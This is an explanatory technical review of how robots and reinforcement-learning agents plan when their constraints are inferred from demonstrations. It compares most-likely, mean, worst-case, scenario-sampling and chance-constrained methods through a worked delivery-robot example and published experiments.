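# Planning under uncertainty about inferred constraints: worst-case, chance-constrained and risk-sensitive methods

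## Planning with inferred constraints: the problem and an example

Planning with inferred constraints is the task of choosing how an agent should act when it has learned its limits from examples instead of being given them. The agent may be a robot arm, a delivery vehicle or a simulated driver. Its limits may concern places it must not enter, actions it must not take, or a total cost it must not exceed. Designers can state some limits outright, but others are hard to specify. For example, how much room a car should leave when merging on a highway depends on weather, speed and traffic, and good drivers keep the right distance without having a formula for it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce the field. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from rewards and rules, while the inverse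 problem is to infer the rules from demonstrations, which are recordings of experts who obeyed them.

Usually many constraints fit the same recordings. The agent still has to act, so it needs a way to choose a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) without knowing which constraint is the real one.

### Why demonstrations leave the constraint open

Suppose a person drives a delivery robot around a site for a week and never goes near the courtyard. The courtyard may be off limits, or no errand may have led that way. The recordings look the same in both cases.

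Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) quantify this in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* with a 5×5 grid that contains a U-shaped unsafe region. Each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, which gives 2^25, or about 33.6 million, candidate regions. A demonstration shows that the cells it crosses are safe but, taken alone, gives no information about the rest. Four demonstrations cross all but eight cells, and each of those eight could still be safe or unsafe, so 2^8, or 256, candidates remain.

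The count drops much further under the stronger assumption that the demonstrator knows the unsafe region and takes the shortest path around it. Every shorter path must then cross at least one unsafe cell. With this inference, one demonstration leaves 11,648 candidates and four leave 3. More demonstrations would not separate the last three, because no task has a shorter path that crosses just one of the two cells still in doubt. A swerve is therefore informative, but a straight drive to the goal reveals nothing about the ground on either side, since no path is shorter than a straight line.

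However many safe demonstrations the learner sees, it also can't be certain about states deep inside a forbidden region. Chou and his co-authors prove that it can be certain only about unsafe states within one time step's travel of the region's edge. But *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) points out that a safe state can always be learned as safe, because some optimal demonstration passes through it.

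The same gap appears in probabilistic models. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that a demonstrator follows a permitted trajectory τ with probability e^r(τ) / Z(C), where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^r over every trajectory that the constraint C permits. A constraint that no demonstration breaks affects the likelihood only through Z. If trajectories through some area would have a total probability of q without the constraint, then forbidding the area multiplies the likelihood of N demonstrations that avoid it by (1 − q)^(−N). For a tempting shortcut with q = 0.5, a ban multiplies the likelihood of ten such demonstrations by 1,024. For an out-of-the-way yard with q = 0.001, a ban multiplies the likelihood of a hundred such demonstrations by only about 1.1, so they provide almost no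 evidence for it.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) reports an example of this problem in a gridworld test. The fifth constraint the algorithm added was a true one. The sixth should have been one of the true constraints outside the demonstrated area, but the algorithm placed it on that area's boundary.

To supply the missing evidence, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn a model of the robot's dynamics from safe demonstrations. They use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and they treat that behaviour as infeasible. This extends the shorter-path argument to unknown dynamics, and it improved constraint recovery over earlier offline methods in simulated robot control. But the synthetic behaviour lies near the demonstrations,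 so it probably provides little evidence about a courtyard that nobody had a reason to approach. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) instead keeps the estimated value of actions in undemonstrated states below the value of demonstrated ones. This is a sensible precaution when the constraint is unknown, but it adds no information about the constraint.

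### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for acting under a constraint is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build it from a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from one state to the next, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a), and a discount factor γ that gives later steps less weight. The agent looks for the policy π that solves:

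maximise J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

The number d is the cost budget. The inequality applies to an expectation, so this is an average-cost or "soft" constraint, and some runs may go over budget if enough others stay under it. A hard constraint requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability one. A limit on motor torque is a typical hard constraint, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. A soft constraint suits wear or energy use, where the total matters.

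The occupancy measure x_π(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which policy π takes action a in state s. The expected cost is the sum of x_π(s, a) · c(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in x_π, so a planner can solve a small CMDP as a linear program.

All of this assumes the cost function c is known. When the constraints are inferred, the planner has a family of cost functions c_θ, one for each hypothesis θ about the rules.

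### The constraint posterior and two kinds of uncertainty

Bayes' rule gives a probability distribution over the family. Given demonstrations D, this constraint posterior is proportional to the likelihood of D under each hypothesis times that hypothesis's prior probability, p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ). Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer constraints from a different kind of data, a person's ranking of groups of demonstrations, which also lets them handle violations of differing severity.

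Where the likelihood is flat, as it is for the unvisited courtyard, the posterior stays close to the prior, so the choice of prior matters a great deal. For example, in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) had seven short videos of a person moving objects safely around a table, and took their prior from an AI model's judgement of which pairs of objects are dangerous together. They call that prior the main driver of generalisation to new objects. They also note that one term of Bayes' rule cannot be computed without unsafe examples, and remove it by assuming that the distance between two objects does not depend on what the objects are.

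A planner can receive the posterior in several forms. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar) infers a distribution over constraints by sampling, so its output is a list of complete guesses. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) computes the set of all parameters that would make the demonstrations locally optimal, such as every size and position of a box-shaped obstacle. It then rescales the prior inside that set and assigns zero probability outside it. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) replaces the boxes with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite number of points are jointly Gaussian. This gives the planner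 a mean and a covariance for the boundary of the safe region. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) switches off random parts of a neural network (dropout) and measures how much the resulting versions disagree about whether a trajectory is allowed. This gives the planner a cost estimate with an uncertainty attached, but no explicit list of alternatives.

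Xu and Liu also distinguish two sources of uncertainty that a planner can easily confuse. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. For example, a wheel may slip on a wet ramp, and no amount of study can predict for certain whether it will slip today. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the robot is allowed to use the ramp. Data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) choose start and goal points so that the next demonstration is likely to touch the part of the constraint boundary they know least about. They recovered constraints more accurately this way than with randomly chosen points, both in simulation and on a real robot arm.

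The distinction matters for planning because the true constraint, though unknown, is fixed. Wheel slips on Monday and Tuesday may be independent, but the status of the ramp is the same on both days. If using it was a violation on Monday, using it in the same way is a violation on every later trip. Violations at different steps of a single trip are correlated for the same reason. The Gaussian-process method accounts for this by treating the true constraint as one draw from the distribution and computing the probability that a whole trajectory is safe under that draw. A planner that treated the steps as independent would get this probability wrong.

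### A delivery robot with four hypotheses

A small example lets us compare planning criteria on equal terms. A delivery robot must cross a site within a cost budget of d = 1 per trip. It can take a corridor, a courtyard, a ramp or a long detour. Its demonstrators had errands only along the outer road, so their drives show that the detour is safe but give little information about the three shorter routes. Four hypotheses about the constraints remain, with posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02.

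| Route | Minutes | Cost under H1 (0.60) | Cost under H2 (0.30) | Cost under H3 (0.08) | Cost under H4 (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Courtyard | 14 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ramp | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Detour | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

H1 rules out nothing, and H2 rules out the corridor. H3 rules out the corridor and the courtyard, and using the courtyard is a far more serious violation. H4 rules out the ramp. The robot picks the fastest acceptable route and does not randomise between routes. Each hypothesis fixes the costs, so a route either exceeds the budget or does not. The only uncertainty in the table is epistemic, about which hypothesis is true.

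### Planning on the most likely or the mean constraint

The simplest approach is to plan as if the most probable hypothesis, here H1, were true. The corridor carries no penalty under H1 and is the fastest route, so the robot takes it.

Much of the early work supports this style of planning because its algorithms return one constraint. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, under which the most probable constraint set is the one that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. This likelihood rises whenever a constraint excludes another trajectory that nobody took, so forbidding everything undemonstrated is a trivial optimum. Liu and colleagues describe the penalties on the size of the constraint set that researchers add to avoid this. The "most likely" constraint therefore depends partly on how strongly its designer prefers small constraint sets. The estimate can also be too permissive.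 In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single careless demonstration that breaks a true constraint stops the algorithm from learning that constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises such methods for providing an estimate with no measure of confidence. In the robot's case, the estimate discards hypotheses with a combined probability of 0.40.

Averaging looks like the obvious repair, since it uses all four hypotheses. The corridor's mean cost is

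0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.76,

which is below the budget of 1. The robot takes the corridor again. Averaging is also convenient to compute. Because expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, the mean of a policy's costs over all hypotheses equals its cost under one averaged cost function, and the planner can hand that function to any ordinary CMDP solver.

Yet the corridor breaks the true constraint if either H2 or H3 holds, which has probability 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. Averaging misses this because it treats a fixed but unknown constraint as if it were redrawn at random on each trip. If it were, the average cost over a hundred trips would settle near 0.76 and the budget would hold in the long run. With one fixed constraint, the average is 0 with probability 0.62 and 2 with probability 0.38, however many trips are made. Ten trips down the corridor therefore produce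 ten violations with probability 0.38 and none with probability 0.62. If the constraint were redrawn independently for each trip, the expected number of violations would still be 3.8, but the probability of at least one would be above 0.99.

The mean can be the right figure for a company running a thousand robots on a thousand unrelated sites, each with its own rules. The average corridor cost across the fleet would probably be close to 0.76, and the company might care only about the total. For a single site, the mean is misleading because it depends on the size of the cost as well as the probability of a violation. If the corridor's cost were 3 instead of 2 under H2 and H3, its mean cost would be 1.14 and the planner would reject it, although the probability of a violation would still be 0.38.

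Whether a 0.38 probability of violation is tolerable depends on the consequences, but it seems far too high for most purposes where a constraint is worth inferring. Given the same table, a planner that obeys every plausible constraint, or that caps the probability of a violation at a few per cent, leaves the corridor for a slower route.

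## Obeying every plausible constraint

Worst-case planning chooses the best policy among those that stay within the cost budget under every constraint consistent with the data, regardless of how probable each constraint is. In the delivery example, every route except the 40-minute detour goes over budget under at least one of the four hypotheses, so a robot that obeys all four takes the detour.

### Why plan for the worst case

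Some constraint violations cannot be undone. If a robot burns out a motor or injures someone, no number of faster trips afterwards makes up for it. The robot also cannot safely test whether such a constraint exists, because the test would violate the constraint if it does.

The posterior probabilities may also be too rough to rely on. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning*, Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal, so their posterior is only a rescaled prior. In their experiments, that prior is uniform over the constraint's parameters. A probability like 0.02 for H4, the hypothesis that rules out the ramp, could therefore depend more on how someone chose to parameterize obstacles than on the demonstrations. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti note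 that the probabilities in such problems are sometimes real frequencies and sometimes only express the importance the designer gives each case.

Imprecise probabilities are a problem because any trade-off depends on them. The ramp saves 20 minutes over the detour. If H4 has probability 0.02, the ramp is worth taking whenever a violation is less bad than losing 1,000 minutes (20 / 0.02). If the probability is 0.2, the break-even point drops to 100 minutes. A planner that obeys all four hypotheses doesn't need this probability. The case for obeying them all is strongest when the harm is permanent and there is a safe option, even a slow one, as there is here.

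### The robust program

Let C be the set of constraints the planner has decided to obey. The robust program is:

maximise J(π)

subject to J_{c_θ}(π) ≤ d for every θ in C

For each hypothesis θ, let F(θ) be the set of policies whose expected cost under c_θ is at most d. A policy satisfies the program exactly when it belongs to F(θ) for every θ in C, so the feasible set is the intersection of these sets. Adding a hypothesis to C either shrinks the intersection or leaves it unchanged, so the best achievable reward can only fall or stay the same. The intersection may be empty, in which case the robot needs another rule for choosing a policy.

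Planning with a short list of hypotheses is no harder than solving an ordinary CMDP, because each hypothesis adds one linear inequality on the occupancy measure and the problem remains a linear program.

A simple way to obey every constraint in C is to build a single cost map that gives each state and action its highest cost under any hypothesis, then choose a policy that stays within budget on that map. This is stricter than necessary. Suppose the robot may randomise, and takes the corridor with probability 1/4, the ramp with probability 1/4 and the detour otherwise. Its expected cost is 0 under H1, 0.5 under H2 and H3, and 1 under H4, so it meets the budget under every hypothesis. On the combined map, its expected cost is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which exceeds the budget, because the map includes costs for both the corridor and the ramp even though no single hypothesis forbids both.

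### How the choice of set changes the plan

"Plausible" needs a definition, and the answer depends heavily on it. One option is to keep every hypothesis with any probability at all. Another is to keep a credible set, adding hypotheses from the most probable downwards until they hold a chosen share of the posterior. In the delivery example the options are:

| Share of the posterior | Hypotheses obeyed | Fastest permitted route | Minutes | Probability of a violation |
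|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | H1, H2, H3, H4 | Detour | 40 | 0 |
| 98% | H1, H2, H3 | Ramp | 20 | 0.02 |
| 90% | H1, H2 | Courtyard | 14 | 0.08 |
| 60% | H1 | Corridor | 10 | 0.38 |

Dropping the least likely 2% of the posterior halves the trip. Planning with the 60% set is the same as planning on the most likely constraint, so that method is an extreme case of worst-case planning.

The last column never exceeds the share of the posterior left out, and this holds in general. Suppose C has posterior probability at least 1 − ε and a policy obeys every constraint in C. The policy can then violate only constraints outside C, which have total probability at most ε, so it satisfies a chance constraint at level ε.

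The converse is false. Take ε = 0.10 and let C be the 98% set. The courtyard satisfies the chance constraint, with a violation probability of 0.08, but breaks H3, which is in C. The gap can be much wider. Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses, each forbidding a different one of 100 routes. Every route has a violation probability of 0.01, but a planner that must obey every hypothesis in a fixed 95% set loses 95 of the routes, which may include all the fast ones. A chance constraint requires only that a policy obey *some* set of hypotheses with total probability at least 1 − ε, and that set can differ from policy to policy.

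### Checking whether a point is guaranteed safe

When the possible constraints form a continuum, such as every size and position of a box-shaped obstacle, the planner cannot list them. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, uses a feasibility check instead. The check is based on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which are equations and inequalities that a locally optimal trajectory must satisfy. A constraint is consistent with the demonstrations if every demonstration satisfies these conditions under that constraint.

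To check a point p, the planner uses a solver to search for a consistent constraint that forbids p. If none exists, p belongs to the guaranteed-safe set. A second search, for a consistent constraint that permits p, shows whether p is guaranteed unsafe. If both searches find a constraint, p may be safe or unsafe, and a worst-case planner avoids it. A related optimisation finds the largest guaranteed-safe box around p, which lets the planner establish that whole regions are safe at once.

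A plan that obeys every constraint consistent with the demonstrations also obeys the real constraint, because the real one is among them. This guarantee requires the demonstrations to be locally optimal and the real constraint to belong to the family the solver searches. In a 2020 test, a simulated robot bartender learned 15 constraint parameters, including how close its arm could come to a customer, from five human demonstrations in virtual reality. The demonstrations were not quite optimal, so the guarantee did not apply, but the method still recovered the safe and unsafe regions completely. Each check took more than ten seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.073 seconds for the simpler constraint of keeping the arm clear of some glassware.

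In another of their tests, one far-fetched explanation was enough to stop the method from guaranteeing that any region was safe or unsafe. The learner was unsure what the demonstrator was minimising, and one version of the test allowed the two unknown weights in that objective to be negative. The demonstrator might then have liked long paths and been avoiding nothing at all. A family of objectives with 20 unknown weights, all of which penalised long paths, still gave full recovery. The result depended much more on whether the family contained an explanation that made the obstacle unnecessary than on how many parameters it had.

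Chou and his co-authors later argued that guaranteed-safe planning is impossible in most realistic settings, because the guaranteed-safe set can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces. In a cluttered home, the demonstrations would have to touch every constraint. Their comparison in a simulated quadrotor maze showed that even when a guaranteed-safe route exists, it can be inefficient. More recent work has also moved away from explicit sets. The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, for example, returns a single learned constraint rather than a set of plausible constraints to intersect.

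### Sampling constraints

Another way to handle a continuum of constraints is to obey a random sample of them. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004) developed this idea, now known as the scenario approach. The planner draws N constraints independently from the posterior and finds a policy that obeys all N. *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) explains that convex problems are usually easy to solve, but are often NP-hard (no efficient general algorithm is known) when they have infinitely many constraints. With only finitely many constraints, the sampled problem is usually easy to solve, but the policy is safe against most constraints instead of all of them.

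How many samples are enough? Let V be the probability that the chosen policy violates a fresh constraint drawn from the posterior, and let n be the number of decision variables. Campi and Garatti prove that for any convex problem:

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i)

The reason is that at most n of the sampled constraints determine the solution. Removing any of the others would leave it unchanged, so they act as a test that the solution has passed. For some problems the bound holds with equality, so no tighter bound holds in general. With n = 10 and ε = 0.01, 2,942 samples bring the right-hand side down to 10⁻⁵, whereas an earlier bound required 8,675.

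If δ is the acceptable probability of drawing an unrepresentative sample, a simpler sufficient condition is:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n)

Because δ appears inside a logarithm, N grows slowly as the required confidence increases. With n = 3 and ε = 0.01, reducing δ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ raises N from 5,206 to 9,811. Campi and colleagues used N = 5,206 to design a device that cancels noise in a system with four uncertain parameters. Their design kept the output variance at or below 1.16 for at least 99% of the possible systems. A design tuned to the nominal parameters removed the noise completely when those parameters were right, but its output variance exceeded 1.16 for some other parameter values. Planning on the single most likely constraint has the same weakness.

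The number of variables is a bigger problem for sequential decisions. On a grid with 100 cells and five actions, the occupancy measure has 500 entries, and the equations linking each cell to its neighbours leave 400 of them free. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the simple formula requires 16,461 samples. That is a lot if each sample comes from slow Bayesian inference, but it may be manageable if samples are quick to generate. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies the same theory to policies, sampling an environment's unknown parameters instead of a constraint. It also proves that replacing each sampled constraint with a more conservative estimate cannot raise the violation probability, which helps when the planner can only estimate the samples.

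The delivery robot's choice between four fixed routes is not a convex problem, but its risk is easy to compute directly. A hundred samples from the posterior all miss H4 with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13. In that case the robot takes the ramp, and otherwise it almost certainly takes the detour. Two robots with the same posterior can therefore end up with trips of 20 and 40 minutes because they drew different samples. Reducing the probability of missing H4 to below 0.01 takes 228 samples. The number of samples therefore also sets how cautious the planner is, and as N grows the planner comes closer to obeying every hypothesis with nonzero probability.

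*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), a recent application, stresses that the bound is distribution-free, meaning it holds whatever the distribution of the uncertainty. This is an advantage, but the bound limits violations only under the distribution that produced the samples, so it does not correct a bad posterior. If the posterior gives H4 too little weight, so will the samples, and the argument for ignoring rough probabilities no longer applies.

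Sampling can also lead to constraint violations in practice. In a 2020 quadrotor simulation, Chou and colleagues tested a planner that kept adding sampled constraints until no trajectory could satisfy them all. It averaged 1.30 violations per run. A planner that chose which constraints to satisfy averaged 0.54, and one that avoided only the regions known to be unsafe averaged 9.10.

### Mixing demonstrated policies

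*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that uses neither a posterior nor a search over constraints. CoCoRL starts from a set of safe demonstrated policies π_1, …, π_k and describes each policy by its feature expectations f(π), the discounted totals of measured quantities such as time spent speeding or driving too close to another car. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, so each constraint has the form φ · f(π) ≤ ξ, with unknown weights φ and an unknown budget ξ.

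Now take a policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones, with non-negative weights λ_i that sum to 1. One such policy picks a demonstrated policy at random at the start of each run. Its cost is

φ · Σ λ_i f(π_i) = Σ λ_i (φ · f(π_i)) ≤ Σ λ_i ξ = ξ.

The argument doesn't depend on the values of φ and ξ, so it holds for every linear constraint that the demonstrations satisfy. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues also prove that for any policy outside the hull, some linear constraint fits the demonstrations and forbids that policy. The hull therefore contains exactly the policies that obey every linear constraint consistent with the demonstrations. An algorithm converts the hull into a list of linear inequalities, and an ordinary CMDP solver then optimizes the policy subject to them. The safety guarantee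 doesn't require the demonstrators to be optimal or the learner to know their rewards.

The hull can exclude policies that look obviously fine. If one driver speeds 20% of the time and never follows too closely, and another follows too closely 20% of the time and never speeds, the hull contains only blends of the two. It excludes a driver who does neither, because the method does not assume that less speeding is safer. The delivery robot has seen only the outer road, so its hull contains only the detour.

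The 2023 experiments tested the method in two settings. The first was a 10 × 10 grid with 20 goals, 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them, and four constraints. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and its reward approached the best safe reward as it received more demonstrations. This held when the goals moved and when actions no longer had the 20% chance of being random that they had in training. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infer rewards or penalties instead of constraints, all failed to learn safe policies. Copying the best demonstrated policy worked as well as CoCoRL until the dynamics changed, and then became unsafe.

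The second setting was a simulated four-way intersection, with five seeds. CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In a separate test it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. Every policy the optimiser found inside the hull was safe, but CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards. With fewer, the hull was small and the optimiser sometimes found no policy in it. The car then fell back on a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned zero reward. The inverse reinforcement learning policies usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed too closely. They broke the rules more often on the new task, probably because a penalty tuned to one reward is the wrong size for another.

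These results are encouraging, but "safe" here means that averages stayed within limits, which allowed speeding in up to 20% of steps and collisions in up to 5%. A policy could meet those limits and still crash on some runs. The proof also assumes that every demonstration is safe and that the features capture everything that matters. A single unsafe demonstration could extend the hull to include policies that violate the constraints, and the method has no way to detect this. Because the feature expectations are estimated from a limited number of recordings, the guarantee in practice allows a small excess over the budget. Ruling out any excess requires a smaller hull, which is sometimes empty.

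### Shrinking the set

One objection to worst-case planning is that it is too cautious, since the robot spends an extra 20 minutes on every trip because of a hypothesis with probability 0.02. A defender can reply that the planner can use a smaller set of hypotheses, such as the 98% set, which permits the ramp.

In the scenario approach, the corresponding reply is to discard some samples after drawing them. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) illustrates this with the narrowest interval that contains a set of random points between 0 and 1. Each round discards the two outermost points, which shrinks the interval. With 99 uniformly distributed points, a new point falls outside the original interval with probability 0.02 on average. After five rounds, which discard ten points, that probability is 0.12. Discarding samples therefore gives the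 planner a better solution but increases the risk by a known amount.

Shrinking the set does reduce over-caution, but it changes the guarantee. The full set keeps the robot safe if any constraint on the list is the true one, whereas the 98% set keeps it safe only if the true constraint is H1, H2 or H3, which is probable according to the posterior. If the prior gave H4 a fifth of the weight it should have had, correcting it would raise H4's probability from 0.02 to about 0.09. A correct 98% set would then include all four hypotheses, and the robot would take the detour. By taking the ramp instead, it runs more than four times the intended risk. The full set gives the same plan under both posteriors.

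Even with the smaller set, the risk does not build up with use. The true constraint is fixed, so the probability of ever breaking it on the ramp stays at 0.02. The designer can also still see exactly which hypotheses the robot is ignoring. These are worth checking, because a credible set ranks hypotheses by probability without considering harm. Going from the 98% set to the 90% set saves six more minutes per trip but adds a 0.08 probability of a cost ten times the budget, and the percentages alone do not show how large that cost is.

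## Capping the probability of a violation

A chance constraint allows any policy whose probability of breaking the true constraint is at most ε. In the delivery example, that probability is 0.38 for the corridor, 0.08 for the courtyard, 0.02 for the ramp and 0 for the detour. With ε = 0.10 the courtyard is the fastest route that qualifies, so the trip takes 14 minutes instead of the detour's 40. With ε = 0.05 the robot takes the ramp, and with ε below 0.02 it takes the detour.

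### Why use the probabilities

A worst-case planner uses only the list of hypotheses and discards their probabilities, which may have taken many demonstrations to estimate. Suppose new evidence swapped the probabilities of H2 and H3, raising the probability that the courtyard is off limits from 0.08 to 0.30. A worst-case planner would still choose the detour, because it obeys all four hypotheses. A planner with ε = 0.10 would switch from the courtyard to the ramp, because the courtyard's risk would now exceed the limit.

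The number ε is also easy to interpret. A site manager can judge whether a one-in-ten chance of using a forbidden route is acceptable without knowing about cost functions. But because the true constraint is fixed, ε refers to uncertainty about what the site forbids, not the share of trips that will break the constraint.

Other planners also cap a failure probability, but define it differently. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) deals with a robot whose permitted region is known but whose dynamics are not known exactly. Its guarantee holds on average over tasks drawn from some distribution, not for each task. A planner that always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth would meet a failure level of 0.10. Comparing guarantees therefore requires checking what each probability is averaged over.

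### The probability that a whole trajectory is safe

In the notation of the constrained Markov decision process, the planner solves:

maximise J(π)

subject to P(J_{c_θ}(π) > d) ≤ ε, with θ drawn from p(θ | D)

For a short list of hypotheses, the probability of a violation is the sum of p(θ | D) over every θ under which the policy exceeds its budget. For forbidden regions, the equivalent requirement is a probability of at least 1 − ε that every state on a trajectory is safe.

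A planner can't calculate a trajectory's risk from the risk of each step alone. Suppose a trajectory has 20 steps, each safe with probability 0.99. The whole trajectory is safe with probability 0.99 if the same hypothesis makes every step unsafe, 0.82 if the steps are independent, and 0.80 if a different hypothesis rules out each step. The planner can keep the total risk within ε by splitting ε among the steps, but this is often more cautious than necessary.

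The formula above can miss violations on individual trips when the policy is randomised. Suppose the robot takes the corridor on a quarter of its trips, chosen at random, and the detour on the rest. Its expected cost is 0.5 under H2 and H3, which is within budget, so the formula gives a violation probability of 0. But the chance of using a forbidden corridor is 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.095 on any given trip, and the chance of doing so at least once approaches 0.38 over many trips. If a single forbidden trip is enough to cause the harm, the designer should cap the probability that the realised cost exceeds the budget, over whatever period matters. The two definitions agree for a robot that doesn't randomise in a world without wheel slips.

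### From demonstrations to a belief and a plan

Chou and colleagues built a planner of this kind in their 2020 work on uncertain constraints. They assume the unknown obstacle is a union of boxes, described by parameters θ such as the positions of the boxes' faces.

The method first finds the consistent set, which contains every θ that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for all the demonstrations. For example, a demonstration that runs along three sides of an obstacle may determine the positions of those sides but not the fourth.

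To compute the set, a solver finds the largest box of parameter values in which every point satisfies the conditions. It removes that box, finds the next largest, and continues until nothing remains. These boxes lie in the space of parameters and not in the room, so a single point in one of them describes an entire obstacle. The solver can handle infinitely many obstacles at once because a linear condition a · θ ≤ b holds throughout a box with centre m and half-widths s exactly when

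a · m + Σ |a_i| s_i ≤ b.

Chou and colleagues prove that this procedure finishes in finitely many rounds when the obstacles are unions of boxes, and that the boxes it finds cover the whole consistent set.

The belief is the prior restricted to the consistent set and rescaled so that its total probability is one. With a uniform prior, the probability of any group of obstacles is the fraction of that set's volume it occupies.

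Finally, the planner chooses a trajectory and several parameter boxes B_1, …, B_n at the same time. It minimises the trajectory's cost subject to three conditions:

- The trajectory is safe under every θ in every box.
- The boxes do not overlap, and they lie inside the consistent set.
- Their total volume is at least (1 − ε) times the volume of the consistent set.

Unlike a planner with a fixed credible set, this one chooses which possible obstacles to disregard while it compares routes.

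Any trajectory that meets these conditions satisfies the chance constraint. It is safe under every θ in the boxes, so its probability of being safe is at least the boxes' share of the volume. But it may not be optimal among the trajectories that satisfy the chance constraint, because boxes can't always fill the set of obstacles that a trajectory avoids.

For example, suppose a crate stands in the corner of a room, and the demonstrations leave its width and depth each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. A robot could cut across the corner along a straight line that meets each wall 1.5 metres from the corner. The line misses the crate when width plus depth is at most 1.5, which has probability 0.875. Because that region of parameter space has a slanted edge, two axis-aligned boxes inside it can cover at most 0.75 of the probability, and three can cover 0.8125. With ε = 0.20, a planner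 limited to two boxes rejects this path and takes a longer one, even though the path's violation probability is only 0.125. A planner with three boxes accepts the path. Adding boxes covers more of the region but slows the optimisation.

When the robot's dynamics or the shape of the constraint are too complicated for this optimisation, Chou and colleagues replace the boxes with obstacles sampled from the belief. The sampled versions can handle more problems, but they are not guaranteed to meet the chance constraint.

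### The maze and the arm

The clearest example of the method's benefit is a simulated quadrotor maze, also from 2020. Five demonstrations showed that there were five obstacles but gave little information about their sizes, which left a belief over 30 parameters. The quadrotor had to cross the maze with as little control effort as possible and could sense obstacles within two metres.

| Planner | Control effort (mean ± standard deviation) |
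|---|---|
| Plans with the belief | 1.28 ± 0.27 |
| Uses only guaranteed-safe space | 6.29 |
| Assumes unknown space is free | 5.51 ± 1.65 |

The planner that used the belief needed about a fifth of the effort of the guaranteed-safe planner. It crossed one region that probably had no obstacle and avoided a likely dead end that the optimistic planner explored. Computing the consistent set took one second and planning took about a minute.

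The planner in this experiment minimised cost divided by the probability of safety instead of using a fixed ε. In the delivery example, with minutes as the cost, that ratio is 16.1 for the corridor (10 / 0.62), 15.2 for the courtyard, 20.4 for the ramp and 40 for the detour, so the robot would take the courtyard. The ratio balances risk against speed but does not limit the risk. If the corridor took 9 minutes instead of 10, its ratio would fall to 14.5 and the robot would take it, despite a violation probability of 0.38.

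The ratio is reasonable when a failed attempt only wastes time. In the maze, Chou and colleagues added constraints that kept the quadrotor able to sense an obstacle and brake before hitting it, so a wrong guess led to a change of route rather than a crash. The maze results therefore show that the probabilities are useful for finding efficient routes. The delivery robot can't sense a rule before breaking it, and the results don't show what it would gain by accepting a 10% chance of doing so.

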